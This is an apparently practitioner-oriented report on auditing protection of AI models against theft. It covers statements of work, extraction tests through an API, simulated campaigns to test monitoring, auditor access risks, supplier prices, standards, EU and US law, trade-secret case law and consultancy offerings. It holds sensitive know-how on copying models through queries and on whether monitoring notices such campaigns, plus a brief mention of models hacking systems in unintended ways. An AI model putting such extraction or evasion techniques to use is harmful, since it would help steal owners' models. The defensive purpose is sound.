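The statement of work should name the models and specify which copies are in scope. If it lists only "the scoring API", the testers won't open the lender's backups or a data scientist's laptop, where a thief might look, because testing a system without permission can be a crime. The owner probably won't know where all the copies are until the auditor has looked, so it works better to define the target as every copy of the model, wherever it is, and to name someone who can quickly approve extra systems during the audit.

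The choice of attacker matters just as much. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a bank that hires a team to break into its vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope. If it fears someone who could talk an employee into opening the vault, it gives the team personnel files. A team with the wrong equipment may well fail, leaving the bank feeling safer than it should. At the lender, testers playing an outsider with a credit card would never try the former contractor's password. RAND's five classes of attacker are a good starting point because they specify people, time and money, but the lender has to add insiders itself.

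The testers' software also limits what they can find. CSET reviewed 23 resources for AI red-teaming and describes one of them, Nvidia's Garak, as centred on prompt injection. A team that relies on such a tool will learn very little about how easily a rival could copy the model, regardless of the scope agreed in the contract. The client should ask which tools the testers will use and what they must build themselves.

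### Access, environment and queries

The audit needs both black-box and white-box access, because black-box access alone would leave the permissions, stray copies and logs unchecked. The extraction test, in which testers try to copy the model through the API, should come first, before anyone on that team has seen the internals. Testers who have read the design documents know more than an outsider would, so their success is weaker evidence of what a real rival could do.

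Testing in a separate environment protects real customers, but that environment may round scores differently from production, have no monitoring, or lack the contractor's old account. The lender could reasonably run the extraction test on a test API if the auditor first confirms that its settings match those of the production API. The permission and monitoring tests have to happen in production.

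The client usually bears the risk that tests will disrupt its systems or damage its data. In April 2024, the UK Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities hired a penetration-testing firm for two years under a *G-Cloud 13 Call-Off Contract*, with individual statements of work to follow. The department accepted that tests might disrupt its systems and agreed to back everything up. The firm accepted no liability for damage that the tests caused to data or systems.

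A good result is almost meaningless if the testers are allowed far fewer queries than the chosen attacker could make. The contract should also specify whether the owner waives its API fees, because testers who have to pay them have a reason to stop early.

### Simulated campaigns

Standard penetration-testing terms can invalidate a test of monitoring. Under one such clause, the Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities had to exempt the testers' servers from any firewall that might react to the tests and block them. This makes sense in an ordinary penetration test, because the client is paying the testers to find flaws, which they can't do while locked out. But if the lender signs the same clause, its defences will be set to ignore a simulated extraction campaign, so the clause should exclude such campaigns.

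The contract also has to name the few people who will know about the campaigns, including someone at any outside company that might react to them. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page, AWS may automatically check Bedrock, its service for running AI models, for breaches of its own or the model providers' terms. An unannounced campaign there might get the client's account flagged.

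A campaign can run for weeks while taking few billed hours. Fifty accounts sending 20 applicants a day need 50 days to submit 50,000, although a consultant might spend only a few hours a week on them. In a two-week engagement, the same accounts would send only 14,000, and the lender would not learn whether its staff would have noticed the campaign in week five.

### Permission from other companies

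If the model runs on somebody else's machines, its owner's consent may not be enough. For example, the Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities had to sign an authorisation form and obtain consent from every third party that hosted, managed or owned a system under test. Otherwise, the testers could suspend the work and charge for cancellation.

The big cloud companies have simplified part of the approval process. According to AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* page, customers may test their own infrastructure without prior approval, but only for listed services. Microsoft stopped requiring approval for tests on its Azure cloud in 2017. An outside consultancy still needs explicit written authorisation from the customer, and Microsoft may interrupt even a valid test.

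Extraction tests are more awkward because Microsoft's *Penetration Testing and Security Research Rules of Engagement* prohibit extracting "model weights, training code, or other aspects of the model itself", as well as automated tests that generate significant traffic. Microsoft presumably wants to protect its own models and its other customers, but the wording makes no exception for a customer's own model. If the lender hosts its scoring model on Azure, it should get written confirmation before the auditor sends 50,000 queries. The same rules encourage customers to test their monitoring, and Microsoft leaves its automated defences on during tests, which suits a simulated campaign.

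A company that has adapted a model on the provider's own servers faces stricter limits. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement forbids customers to reverse engineer its services, bypass its rate limits or use outputs to develop competing models. OpenAI's business terms also prohibit "model extraction or stealing attacks". A client shouldn't have to argue with its supplier that a copy the auditor deletes after a month doesn't compete with anyone. Without the provider's permission, the auditor has to drop the extraction test and check only the client's side, such as its access keys and logs. The report should then say clearly that nobody tested whether the model can be copied.

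### Exclusions, evidence and the retest

Every audit has exclusions, and they are dangerous when they aren't written down. If the contract rules out deceiving staff, the audit doesn't show whether a rival could trick or bribe an employee. A reader of the report who doesn't know about the exclusion will assume that the testers tried to deceive staff.

The contract should also list what the auditor will hand over. CSET points out that summary figures limit what the client can analyse or verify afterwards. For an extraction test, the lender should ask for the queries and answers, the code that trained the copy and the control, and the scores for each group of applicants. With only an overall success rate, the lender couldn't check the results for the self-employed or repeat the test after changing the API.

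A retest checks whether the repairs worked. If the lender rounds its scores after a successful extraction, repeating the original 21 queries could make the problem look solved, even though a few hundred queries would probably still recover the model. The testers should therefore be free to adapt their attack, and the contract should set the retest's price and deadline.

### The auditor as a way in

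By the end of the audit, the auditor's laptop may be the best target for someone trying to steal the model. It could hold the location of every copy, a list of the accounts that can read them, the thresholds that trigger alarms, any unfixed flaws and a working imitation of the model.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, give the most detailed account of this risk. They work with RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, and drew on 39 experts, including staff of AI laboratories and the outside organisations that evaluate their models. Their access-risk matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of harm. "High" means that the attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" that the access helps, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. These are the ratings that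 bear most on theft, with a dash where the matrix has none:

| What the evaluator can reach | Model theft | Rebuilding the model from know-how | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, read only | High | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Model internals, with power to change them | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High |
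| Training data | – | High | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

The row on evaluation results also applies to the audit report itself, so emailing the report around the company is a security risk even if the auditor never accessed the weights.

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. Google supported the project, which considered only closed frontier models and left out models with narrow uses such as credit scoring. At least one rating looks too low for the lender. The researchers rate queries "medium" for model theft, but 21 answers are enough to reconstruct the lender's scoring model, which meets the paper's own definition of "high".

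Some of the paper's examples show how giving trusted outsiders access can lead to leaks and theft. In 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In 2025, thieves stole the access tokens of a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records, then used the tokens to copy large volumes of data. An auditor's password or copy of the weights could leak in the same way, though neither case involved an auditor.

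Most of the safeguards that Hurel and colleagues recommend are common in ordinary security. Before the audit, the client checks the consultancy's security and screens the auditors. During the audit, the auditors get only the access each test needs, log in with hardware keys and work in an environment from which they can't export weights, while the client reviews their sessions. Their credentials expire automatically afterwards. The Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities went further by supplying testers with its own managed devices and requiring security clearance.

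Hurel and colleagues suggest a strict ban on "distillation-style" logging of data during an evaluation, which would make an extraction test impossible because the test consists of such logging. The contract therefore needs a written exception that names the accounts, the number of answers and the date by which the auditor will delete both the answers and the copied model. The department's contract allowed, by default, up to 12 months after it ended for destroying the buyer's data, which is far too long to leave a working copy of the lender's model on the auditor's computer.

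The client should also check how much it could recover if the auditor lost the model. The Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities agreed to cap the firm's yearly liability for loss of or damage to its data at 125 percent of the charges. On a £32,000 audit, the cap would be £40,000, far less than the $2 million the lender in the earlier example spent on its model. The contract's standard terms leave liability unlimited under separate indemnities, including those for confidentiality and intellectual property, and the lender should insist on similar ones. Even then, a small consultancy may be unable to pay much more than its insurance covers, which in this contract had to be at least £1 million per claim.

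### What suppliers charge

Consultancies rarely advertise prices for this work, but suppliers to the British government publish day rates on a marketplace called G-Cloud. One supplier's *Services Rate Card* from January 2026 lists AI penetration testing at £1,600 a day, a third more than the £1,200 for ordinary penetration testing under CREST, an industry accreditation scheme. But the same card lists a conventional red-team exercise at £1,800, which suggests that the supplier charges extra for specialists in general. The supplier's *Services Rate Card* from May 2024 had no entry for AI testing and listed CREST testing at £1,000.

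Razorthorn Security's *Cybersecurity Consulting & Testing Pricing Matrix* (2025) lists no premium for AI red teaming, which has the same range as ordinary red teaming, £1,000 to £1,350. An earlier listing, Razorthorn Security's *AI Red Teaming*, gave a range of £950 to £1,250.

Two other listings, Somniac Security's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Security Consulting* and 2T Security's *Artificial Intelligence*, offer advice on AI security but no testing. For comparison, the table also includes general security testing from Pen Test Partners, from Somerford Associates' *GCloud 15 Price List* (2026) and from Arcanum's *G-Cloud 15 Pricing Document* (2026). Undated listings marked "G-Cloud 14" come from the edition of the marketplace for which suppliers were filing prices in 2024.

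| Supplier | Service | Price per day | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Services Rate Card* | AI penetration testing | £1,600 | January 2026 |
| *Services Rate Card* | CREST penetration testing | £1,200 | January 2026 |
| Razorthorn Security | AI red teaming | £1,000–£1,350 | October 2025 |
| Razorthorn Security | Penetration testing | £900–£1,150 | October 2025 |
| Somniac Security | AI security advice | £900–£1,500 | G-Cloud 14 |
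| 2T Security | AI security advice | £450–£1,800 | G-Cloud 14 |
| Pen Test Partners | General security testing | £1,200–£1,750 | G-Cloud 14 |
| Somerford Associates | Penetration testing | £1,480 | January 2026 |
| Arcanum | General security testing | £850–£1,690 | January 2026 |

These are list prices for general work, and none of the AI listings mentions model extraction or theft. A team that can train a good copy of a language model may well charge more. Work outside normal hours can also raise the price. Somerford Associates charges £370 an hour for it, twice its daytime rate, so a client who wants access to the weights folder tested overnight may want to ask whether a script could do it.

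### A worked example

Suppose the lender now has to protect both its credit-scoring model and a language model that explains lending decisions to the same car dealers and comparison websites, also through an API. The lender built the language model by further training a model whose weights anyone can download, using its underwriters' notes. Only the result of that extra training is secret, and it is stored in a separate file small enough to email. Both models run on rented cloud servers.

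A draft scope might look like this:

| Decision | The lender's choice |
|---|---|
| Models and copies | Every copy of the scoring model and of the language model's secret file, including backups, laptops and the cloud host |
| Attackers | A rival lender with $50,000 and fifty accounts; a former contractor whose password still works |
| Access | Customer accounts first; then read-only access to permissions, logs and system designs |
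| Environment | A matching test API for extraction; production for everything else |
| Query budget | 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 applicants for the scoring model; 10,000 questions for the language model |
| Simulated campaigns | Three, over 50 days; only the chief executive and the head of security know |
| Outside permission | Written confirmation from the cloud host |
| Exclusions | Bribery, physical break-ins, attacks by states |
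| Evidence and report | All queries, answers, code and scores; a list of everything left untested |
| Retest | Within 60 days of the report; the auditor then deletes both copies |

The next table splits a 20-day audit between its three parts and shows what might remain if the lender could pay for only five days. The split is illustrative, and another auditor could reasonably choose a different one. Both lengths are realistic, since *G-Cloud 15 Pricing* (2026), a price list for general security risk assessments, offers packages of 5, 10 and 20 days at £975 a day.

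| Part | Task | Days in a 20-day audit | Days in a 5-day audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls | Find the copies | 2 | 1 |
| | Test permissions, suppliers' accounts and logs | 3 | 2 |
| | Write up | 1 | ½ |
| | Retest | 1 | 0 |
| Extraction resistance | Copy the scoring model | 2 | 1 |
| | Copy the language model | 4 | 0 |
| | Write up | 1 | ½ |
| | Retest | 1 | 0 |
| Monitoring | Prepare and run three campaigns | 3 | 0 |
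| | Run the detector on past traffic | 1 | 0 |
| | Write up | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **20** | **5** |

At £1,600 a day, the full audit costs £32,000 before any VAT, travel or rented computing. That includes £11,200 for access controls, £12,800 for extraction and £8,000 for monitoring. The same 20 days would cost £20,000 to £27,000 at Razorthorn Security's AI red-teaming rates. The lender could also question paying the AI rate for checking permissions. The *Services Rate Card* lists technical security auditing at £1,300 a day, which would cut the cost of the seven days of access work by £2,100.

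The language model takes twice as long to copy as the scoring model because the testers have to train an imitation and judge its answers. They don't have to train a control, since anyone can download the model that the lender started from. The monitoring part doesn't include a retest because repeating the slowest campaign would take another 50 days.

The five-day audit costs £8,000 and would probably still find two of the lender's worst problems, which are the contractor's password and the fact that 21 queries are enough to copy the scoring model. But it leaves out the language model's API, all the simulated campaigns and both retests. With one day to find copies, the auditor would probably look only for the scoring model and miss the language model's secret file on somebody's laptop.

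If £32,000 is too much to spend at once, the lender should buy the five days first and fix any problems found. The monitoring test can wait until the API returns coarser scores, because until then copying the scoring model takes too few queries for anyone to notice.

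## Which standards and laws can an audit be measured against?

An audit in the strict sense needs requirements written beforehand, and several standards and laws now mention the theft or copying of AI models. Most of them let an auditor check that the owner has a particular control or has run a particular test. None sets a limit on how good a copy an attacker may get for a given amount of money, so the owner has to set that limit. The laws that deal specifically with model weights bind only frontier developers. An audit of an ordinary lender can use some voluntary standards, one vague clause of EU law, and trade-secret law, which protects a model only if its owner has tried to keep it secret.

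### A checklist that mentions extraction

The most useful checklist for the lender is the AI Controls Matrix, a voluntary list of controls from an industry body for cloud security. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) give auditors steps for checking each control at a company that develops, trains and distributes models. The lender roughly fits that description, though it only has to follow the matrix if a customer's contract says so. These are the entries that bear most directly on theft:

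| Control | What the auditor looks for | How the lender could fail |
|---|---|---|
| AIS-05, security testing | Adversarial tests, for example of extraction, and repairs afterwards | It has never tried to copy its own models |
| AIS-08, API security | "Key mitigations against injection attacks or model theft" | The API returns exact probabilities and accepts unlimited queries |
| LOG-03, monitoring | Alerts for events such as "model parameter extraction attempts" | Only failed logins set off an alert |
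| MDS-06, adversarial threats | A separate threat analysis for each model, with simulated attacks | One general analysis covers both models |
| A&A-02, independent audits | An audit at least once a year that covers training and deployment systems | The last audit covered only the office network |

An auditor could fail the lender on any of these, but the lender could dispute the finding. Each entry has a control, which states what the company must do, and guidelines, which suggest how to check it. The AIS-05 control requires only a testing strategy with acceptance criteria, while "extraction" appears in the guidelines, in a list of examples. A company that had tested for poisoned training data but never for copying could therefore claim to meet the control. A client who wants an extraction test should write one into the statement of work instead of just citing the matrix.

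The guidelines also set no minimum effort, so an extraction test can be anything from a hundred queries in an afternoon to a million over a month. The text still needs some editing, because the document is for model providers but its guidance on safe file formats is addressed to a different kind of supplier.

Some controls that sound relevant have little to do with theft. MDS-08 requires regular checksums of the model's files, and MDS-09 requires a cryptographic signature. Both show whether someone has changed a file, but copying a file doesn't change it, so the lender could pass both controls even if its model had been stolen.

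### What OWASP covers

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software flaws, runs the AI Exchange, a free online guide to AI security. OWASP's *Input threats* calls extraction "model exfiltration" and recommends monitoring, limiting queries and access, detecting inputs that are odd or that methodically cover every possibility, and watermarking. But if attackers can use a model intensively, it is "typically hard to protect against model exfiltration", according to the guide.

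OWASP suggests estimating how many queries an attack needs and how long a rate limit would delay it, which gives an auditor a number to check. At one query a minute, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about a week. Submitting 50,000 invented applicants to the lender would take nearly five weeks, which gives the staff a fair chance of noticing, but the 21 queries needed to work out the scoring model exactly would take 21 minutes.

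Coarser scores would help much more against those 21 queries, but OWASP lists them under its general controls for every attack that works through a model's inputs, not under its controls for model exfiltration. An auditor who uses only the exfiltration list would miss the lender's cheapest repair.

OWASP's *AI security testing* has no test procedure for model exfiltration. It gives nine steps for testing prompt injection, from collecting known attacks to repeating the tests regularly. Testers pair each malicious input with a way of detecting success. If the input asks for John's phone number, for instance, the software looks for a series of digits in the answer. The test fails if the possible harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is. The guide also gives a detailed four-step procedure for evasion, which means finding inputs that make a model give a wrong answer.

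The testing guide in OWASP's AI Exchange briefly describes model exfiltration in its list of threats to predictive models, such as the lender's scoring model. Its list for generative models omits exfiltration, although the AI Exchange elsewhere mentions the distillation attacks that Anthropic reported in February 2026. The omission may be an editing mistake, since the guide refers readers to all the threats on the site. Still, a consultancy that promises to test extraction "according to OWASP" has no OWASP procedure to follow, so the client should ask what it will do instead.

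Extraction audits could usefully borrow one idea from the evasion procedure, its limit on effort. Testers keep searching until they have put in as much effort as the relevant attacker would be able and willing to, which is much like a query budget. They may also train a substitute model and practise on it. In the guide's example, the target estimates a horse's age from a photograph, and the tester trains the substitute on a database of horse pictures with known ages. Because that substitute never learns from the target's answers, it resembles the control in an extraction test and can't show how much an attacker could learn from those answers.

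The guide's review of testing tools also contains little about copying. Its coverage tables list only one of ten open-source tools, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, as testing for "model theft by use". That tool works with tabular data such as loan applications, so it might suit the scoring model. The review describes the tools as they were in September 2024, and some of the others may have added such tests since.

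### Catalogues and certificates

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. It has separate entries for extracting a model through its API, reconstructing training data and working out whether a particular record was in the training data. ATLAS sets no requirements for model owners, so they cannot pass or fail an audit against it. It is still useful in contracts, because a proposal that names the ATLAS entry for extracting a model is much harder to misread than one that offers only "extraction testing".

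ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and a certifier can refuse a certificate to a company that doesn't meet it. The company has to assess its risks, decide what to do about them and follow its own procedures. If the lender's assessment rates copying as a serious risk, the certifier will check whether the lender did what it planned. If the assessment barely mentions copying, the lender could probably get its certificate even if its API returned probabilities to ten decimal places. OWASP finds that the standard covers monitoring only "on a high abstraction level". It also notes that ISO 27002, a guide to general security controls, gives no details on detecting attacks on AI.

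A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a service company's controls, using criteria from the American accounting profession. In a Type II report, the accountant checks whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists any exceptions. The company describes which systems are in scope. If the lender includes the storage that holds its weights, the report can be good evidence about passwords, permissions and departing staff, but it won't show what a customer can learn from the scores.

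The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to collect SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates as evidence, and then to confirm that they cover the training environment, the data pipelines and the deployment systems. This check is useful for buyers too, because a company may have a certificate that covers its customer database but none that covers its models.

AIUC-1 is a newer certificate for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which connects certification with insurance. Its requirements include outside adversarial testing and safeguards against scraping an AI system's public endpoints, so it comes closer to covering extraction than SOC 2 does. But a safeguard against scraping might be only a rate limit. The scoring model also isn't an agent, so the lender would be paying for a certificate designed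 for another product.

NIST is developing AI "overlays" that auditors may find more useful. Each overlay, as proposed in August 2025, is a selection from NIST's large catalogue of security controls, tailored to a particular use, such as adapting predictive models or developing AI systems. The catalogue is already mandatory for US federal agencies and voluntary for private companies. An auditor can check an overlay's controls one at a time. The parties should name the exact version in the contract, since NIST can change a draft between the signing and the report.

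### What EU law asks of the lender

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for ordinary companies to "high-risk" uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that could deny someone a loan as an example, so these rules can apply to the lender if it does business in the EU. They generally wouldn't apply to a model that predicts demand for car parts.

Article 15 of the act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". According to the text on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, the technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack. Most of these involve tampering with the model or fooling it, but the list ends with "confidentiality attacks or model flaws".

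The act doesn't define "confidentiality attacks". Extraction fits the ordinary meaning because it reveals something the owner meant to keep secret, and OWASP also classes it as a breach of the model's confidentiality. But these rules exist to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and when a rival copies the scoring model, the lender is harmed but the borrowers lose nothing. A regulator could reasonably decide that the clause covers only attacks that expose borrowers' data. The broader reading seems more natural, but a lender shouldn't count on either until a regulator or court has ruled. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in this article and the equivalent rules for general-purpose models.

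The lender also has time to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lawmakers amended the act this year and postponed these rules. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery. An auditor can't yet find the lender in breach of Article 15, and can only say whether it looks ready.

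Auditing against EU law is difficult because the EU's "harmonised standards" are incomplete. Companies that follow these standards will be legally presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

For credit scoring, the act lets the provider assess its own system (a first-party assessment), so an outsider may never check it. The *Article 15* page from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, lists some yes-or-no questions for showing compliance. One asks whether the company has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. A lender could truthfully answer yes even if its system did badly in those tests, so an auditor should read the test report before marking yes.

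### Rules for frontier developers

The remaining instruments bind only the largest developers, or in two cases only those that signed up.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it requires | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | "An adequate level of cybersecurity" for the model and its infrastructure | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
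| EU code of practice, security chapter | Those of the same providers that sign | A security goal and measures to meet it | Published July 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Published practices for securing unreleased weights | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with the same revenue threshold | A published safety framework and reports of critical incidents | January 1, 2027 |
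| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits | Audits start in 2028 |
| White House accord | Six companies | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | First deadline December 31, 2026 |

Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models. It doesn't cover the lender's language model, because the lender only gave an existing model a little extra training. An auditor can't measure "adequate" protection, so most of the detail comes from the code of practice. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says the code's security measures are meant to prevent unauthorised release, access or theft throughout the model's life.

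Under the code, each developer first sets a "Security Goal" and then chooses measures to meet it. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says these measures include preventing unauthorised network access, protecting unreleased model parameters and guarding against insiders. An auditor can fail a developer that misses its own goal. If the goal is to stop criminal gangs, roughly the attackers in RAND's SL3, a control doesn't fail just because a foreign intelligence service could defeat it. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) partly makes up for modest goals, because signatories accept that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art". An auditor could cite this against a developer with outdated storage, but experts disagree about what the state of the art is.

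The measures that ALLAI lists protect files and networks. None of them addresses distillation, which developers complained about for most of 2026. The code is also voluntary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a developer can show compliance with the act in other ways. Signing the code does not bring the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested such a standard for general-purpose models by October 2026.

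California's law is the most specific about weights. It requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how it secures unreleased model weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. An auditor can compare the developer's practice with this framework, provided the commitments in it are specific. For example, an auditor can easily check a rule that "two people must approve every copy", but almost any practice would satisfy "we use industry-leading safeguards".

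The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but exfiltration of a frontier model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a rival stole a whole model without causing such harm, the developer might not have to tell the state, since the law is meant to protect public safety rather than the developer's property.

New York's law is similar in outline, but developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from the payments news site The Paypers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Those audits will presumably rely heavily on the developers' own published frameworks. If so, a developer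 that promises little about protecting its weights will have an easier audit than one that promises a lot, and it would help state officials to read the frameworks before the audits.

The White House accord has attracted more attention but deals less with theft. President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump called it morally binding and that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its main passages. Companies must monitor their models for dangerous abilities in areas like cybersecurity and biosecurity, and make sure the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An outside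 auditor then assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". These controls address harm that a model might do, and the quoted passages don't mention model theft.

In December, the six companies agreed that by December 31 each would form an internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract with one who never examines where the weights are stored. Customers therefore can't infer from a developer having "an external auditor under the accord" that its models are protected against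 theft.

### Trade-secret law

Trade-secret law protects companies of any size without registration. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information qualifies if it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily learn it by proper means, and its owner has taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret". The EU's trade secrets directive similarly requires "reasonable steps under the circumstances". Weights, training code and the lender's discovery about utility payments could all qualify.

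Security measures can be reasonable even if they fail to prevent a theft. The jury that convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding had to accept that the stolen documents were trade secrets, and the criminal law defines them the same way. So the jury must have found that Google took reasonable measures, even though Ding had uploaded confidential files for about a year without anyone stopping him. What counts as reasonable depends on the company and the secret's value. A court might well expect the lender to close a contractor's account when the contract ends, but it wouldn't expect the lender to build an isolated network.

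Extraction is a harder case because, under the act, reverse engineering is not an improper way to learn a secret. Someone who buys a product and works out how it was made has generally done nothing wrong. Bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty to keep the secret are improper, so a rival that opens accounts under false names is in a weaker legal position than a car dealer that studies the scores it has paid for.

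The closest decided case is probably *Compulife Software v. Newman*. Compulife had a database of life insurance premiums and offered individual quotes free on its website. The defendants had a hacker use a program to collect more than 43 million quotes, and used the data for a competing service. In 2020, a US federal appeals court held that taking the quotes could still be misappropriation even though each one was publicly available. The court said that looking up quotes by hand would almost certainly be proper, but that using a bot to collect more than any person could by hand might not be. In 2024, the same court upheld a finding that the defendants had misappropriated a trade secret.

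This case would be very helpful to a lender whose rival had submitted 50,000 invented applicants, but the facts differ. The defendants took the contents of a database, whereas an extraction attack reconstructs a model that never leaves the owner's servers. Some of the defendants had also obtained Compulife's software by deception. The decision binds only the federal courts of Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

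It would be little help against the exact attack on the scoring model, because anyone can quickly type in 21 applications by hand. The rival could also argue that a formula that can be discovered with 21 ordinary queries and some school algebra is "readily ascertainable" and therefore isn't a trade secret. The lender can strengthen its position by returning coarser scores and by forbidding reverse engineering in its customer contracts. The contract ban would at least let it sue a dealer for breach.

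### What a court might do with the audit report

An audit report is most useful to an owner in court if it predates the theft. Suppose the lender's report from March lists every copy of the scoring model, shows that four named people could download it, and records that the auditor tried a former contractor's password and it no longer worked. If somebody takes the model in September, the lender has an outsider's dated account of the reasonable measures it took to protect the model. The lender's own staff could testify to the same things, but the thief's lawyers would point out that they work for the lender.

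The extraction test may also help show that the model was not readily ascertainable, for example if the testers needed 50,000 queries and three weeks of skilled work to make a mediocre copy. The lender would also need logs showing that this rival sent the queries. OWASP describes a way to make logs more convincing, in which the system signs a record of each input, output and model version, and an independent service timestamps it. The rival then can't plausibly claim that the lender backdated an entry.

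The same report can seriously harm the model's owner if nobody acts on it. The auditor might have found eleven people with access instead of four, and a contractor's password that still worked. If the lender filed the report and changed nothing, and the contractor downloaded the model six months later, the lender would struggle to call it an oversight. It knew about the password and left the account open despite a written recommendation, so the defence could easily argue that its security measures were unreasonable. A customer or investor who lost money might also use the report against the lender.

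Owners sometimes have a lawyer commission an audit to keep the report confidential, but a court can still order them to disclose it. Capital One, a US bank, already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant to respond to security incidents when it suffered a data breach in 2019. Its outside lawyers then signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would do the same work but report to them. Customers suing the bank asked for the report, and in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over. The court found that Mandiant would have written much the same report even without a lawsuit. The bank had also given it to about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountants.

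A routine security audit would probably be even harder to protect from disclosure than Mandiant's investigation of a breach, since the audit's main purpose has nothing to do with litigation. An owner that wants to rely on the report in court also can't easily show the pages about good access controls and withhold the pages about the contractor.

The lender should therefore assume that a hostile lawyer will read the report and everything the lender wrote in response. For each finding, it should record who will fix the problem and by when, then keep the result of the retest. It doesn't have to fix everything, but if it decides that honeypots aren't worth the money, for example, a short dated note explaining why will look much better than no explanation.

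Not commissioning an audit, which some owners may consider safer, removes only one piece of evidence. The other side's expert could still find the contractor's open account in the system's records, and the lender would have no independent evidence that it had tried to protect the model.

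## What do consultancies sell, and what do enterprises still lack?

Because the standards contain so little on testing for model theft, buyers mostly depend on what consultancies choose to offer. Of the eight firms compared below, four advertise some form of extraction test and two advertise a review of who can reach the weights. None advertises running an extraction campaign to test whether the owner's monitoring would detect it. That omission matters a great deal to a lender with a valuable scoring model, but much less to the many companies that only rent a chatbot.

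### What eight firms advertise

IOActive comes closest to covering access, extraction and monitoring. Its *One prompt can turn your chatbot into an exfiltration channel* lists fourteen engagements, including "Infrastructure and model custody", which starts from the question of who can reach the client's weights. That engagement includes "observability for anomalous use", which presumably means checking whether the client could see unusual activity. This would be a start, but it would not test whether anyone reacts when unusual queries are sent.

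In the fourteen summaries, "extraction" refers only to system prompts, personal data and passwords. Beyond the summaries, IOActive says it also considers "extraction risks" when it assesses a model. Another IOActive page, *What are AI/ML security services?*, describes simulated attempts to copy a model through its API. But that page still contains notes to its writers about "AEO", which usually stands for answer engine optimisation (getting AI search tools to quote a website), so it may be better evidence of what the firm wants people to find than of what its testers do.

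KoreLogic's four core services are reviewing the design of AI systems, testing AI applications, testing AI agents, and examining AI products that a client buys from other vendors. It lists "model extraction and theft attacks" further down, among its supporting capabilities. NetSPI's *AI / LLM Penetration Testing* mentions extraction only under custom testing, so a client who orders the ordinary web application test shouldn't expect it.

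The French firm Quarkslab addresses model copying most directly. It simulates extraction against models in production, attacks the servers that run them and checks whether APIs expose weights or architecture. It also exaggerates on its page, where it puts the attacker's cost of extracting weights through an API at zero. Carlini and colleagues estimated $2,000 to $8,000 for a single layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Quarkslab also says an audit is mandatory for every high-risk system in the EU, but a credit-scoring company may assess its own system.

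Trail of Bits' *AI/ML Security* offers a review of the whole process of building and running a model, including weaknesses that could give someone access to its parameters. It doesn't mention copying a model through its API. The firm publishes some of its reports, so a buyer can see what earlier clients received. Its four public AI engagements took between two and five person-weeks each, which suggests that the 20-day audit sketched earlier is realistic.

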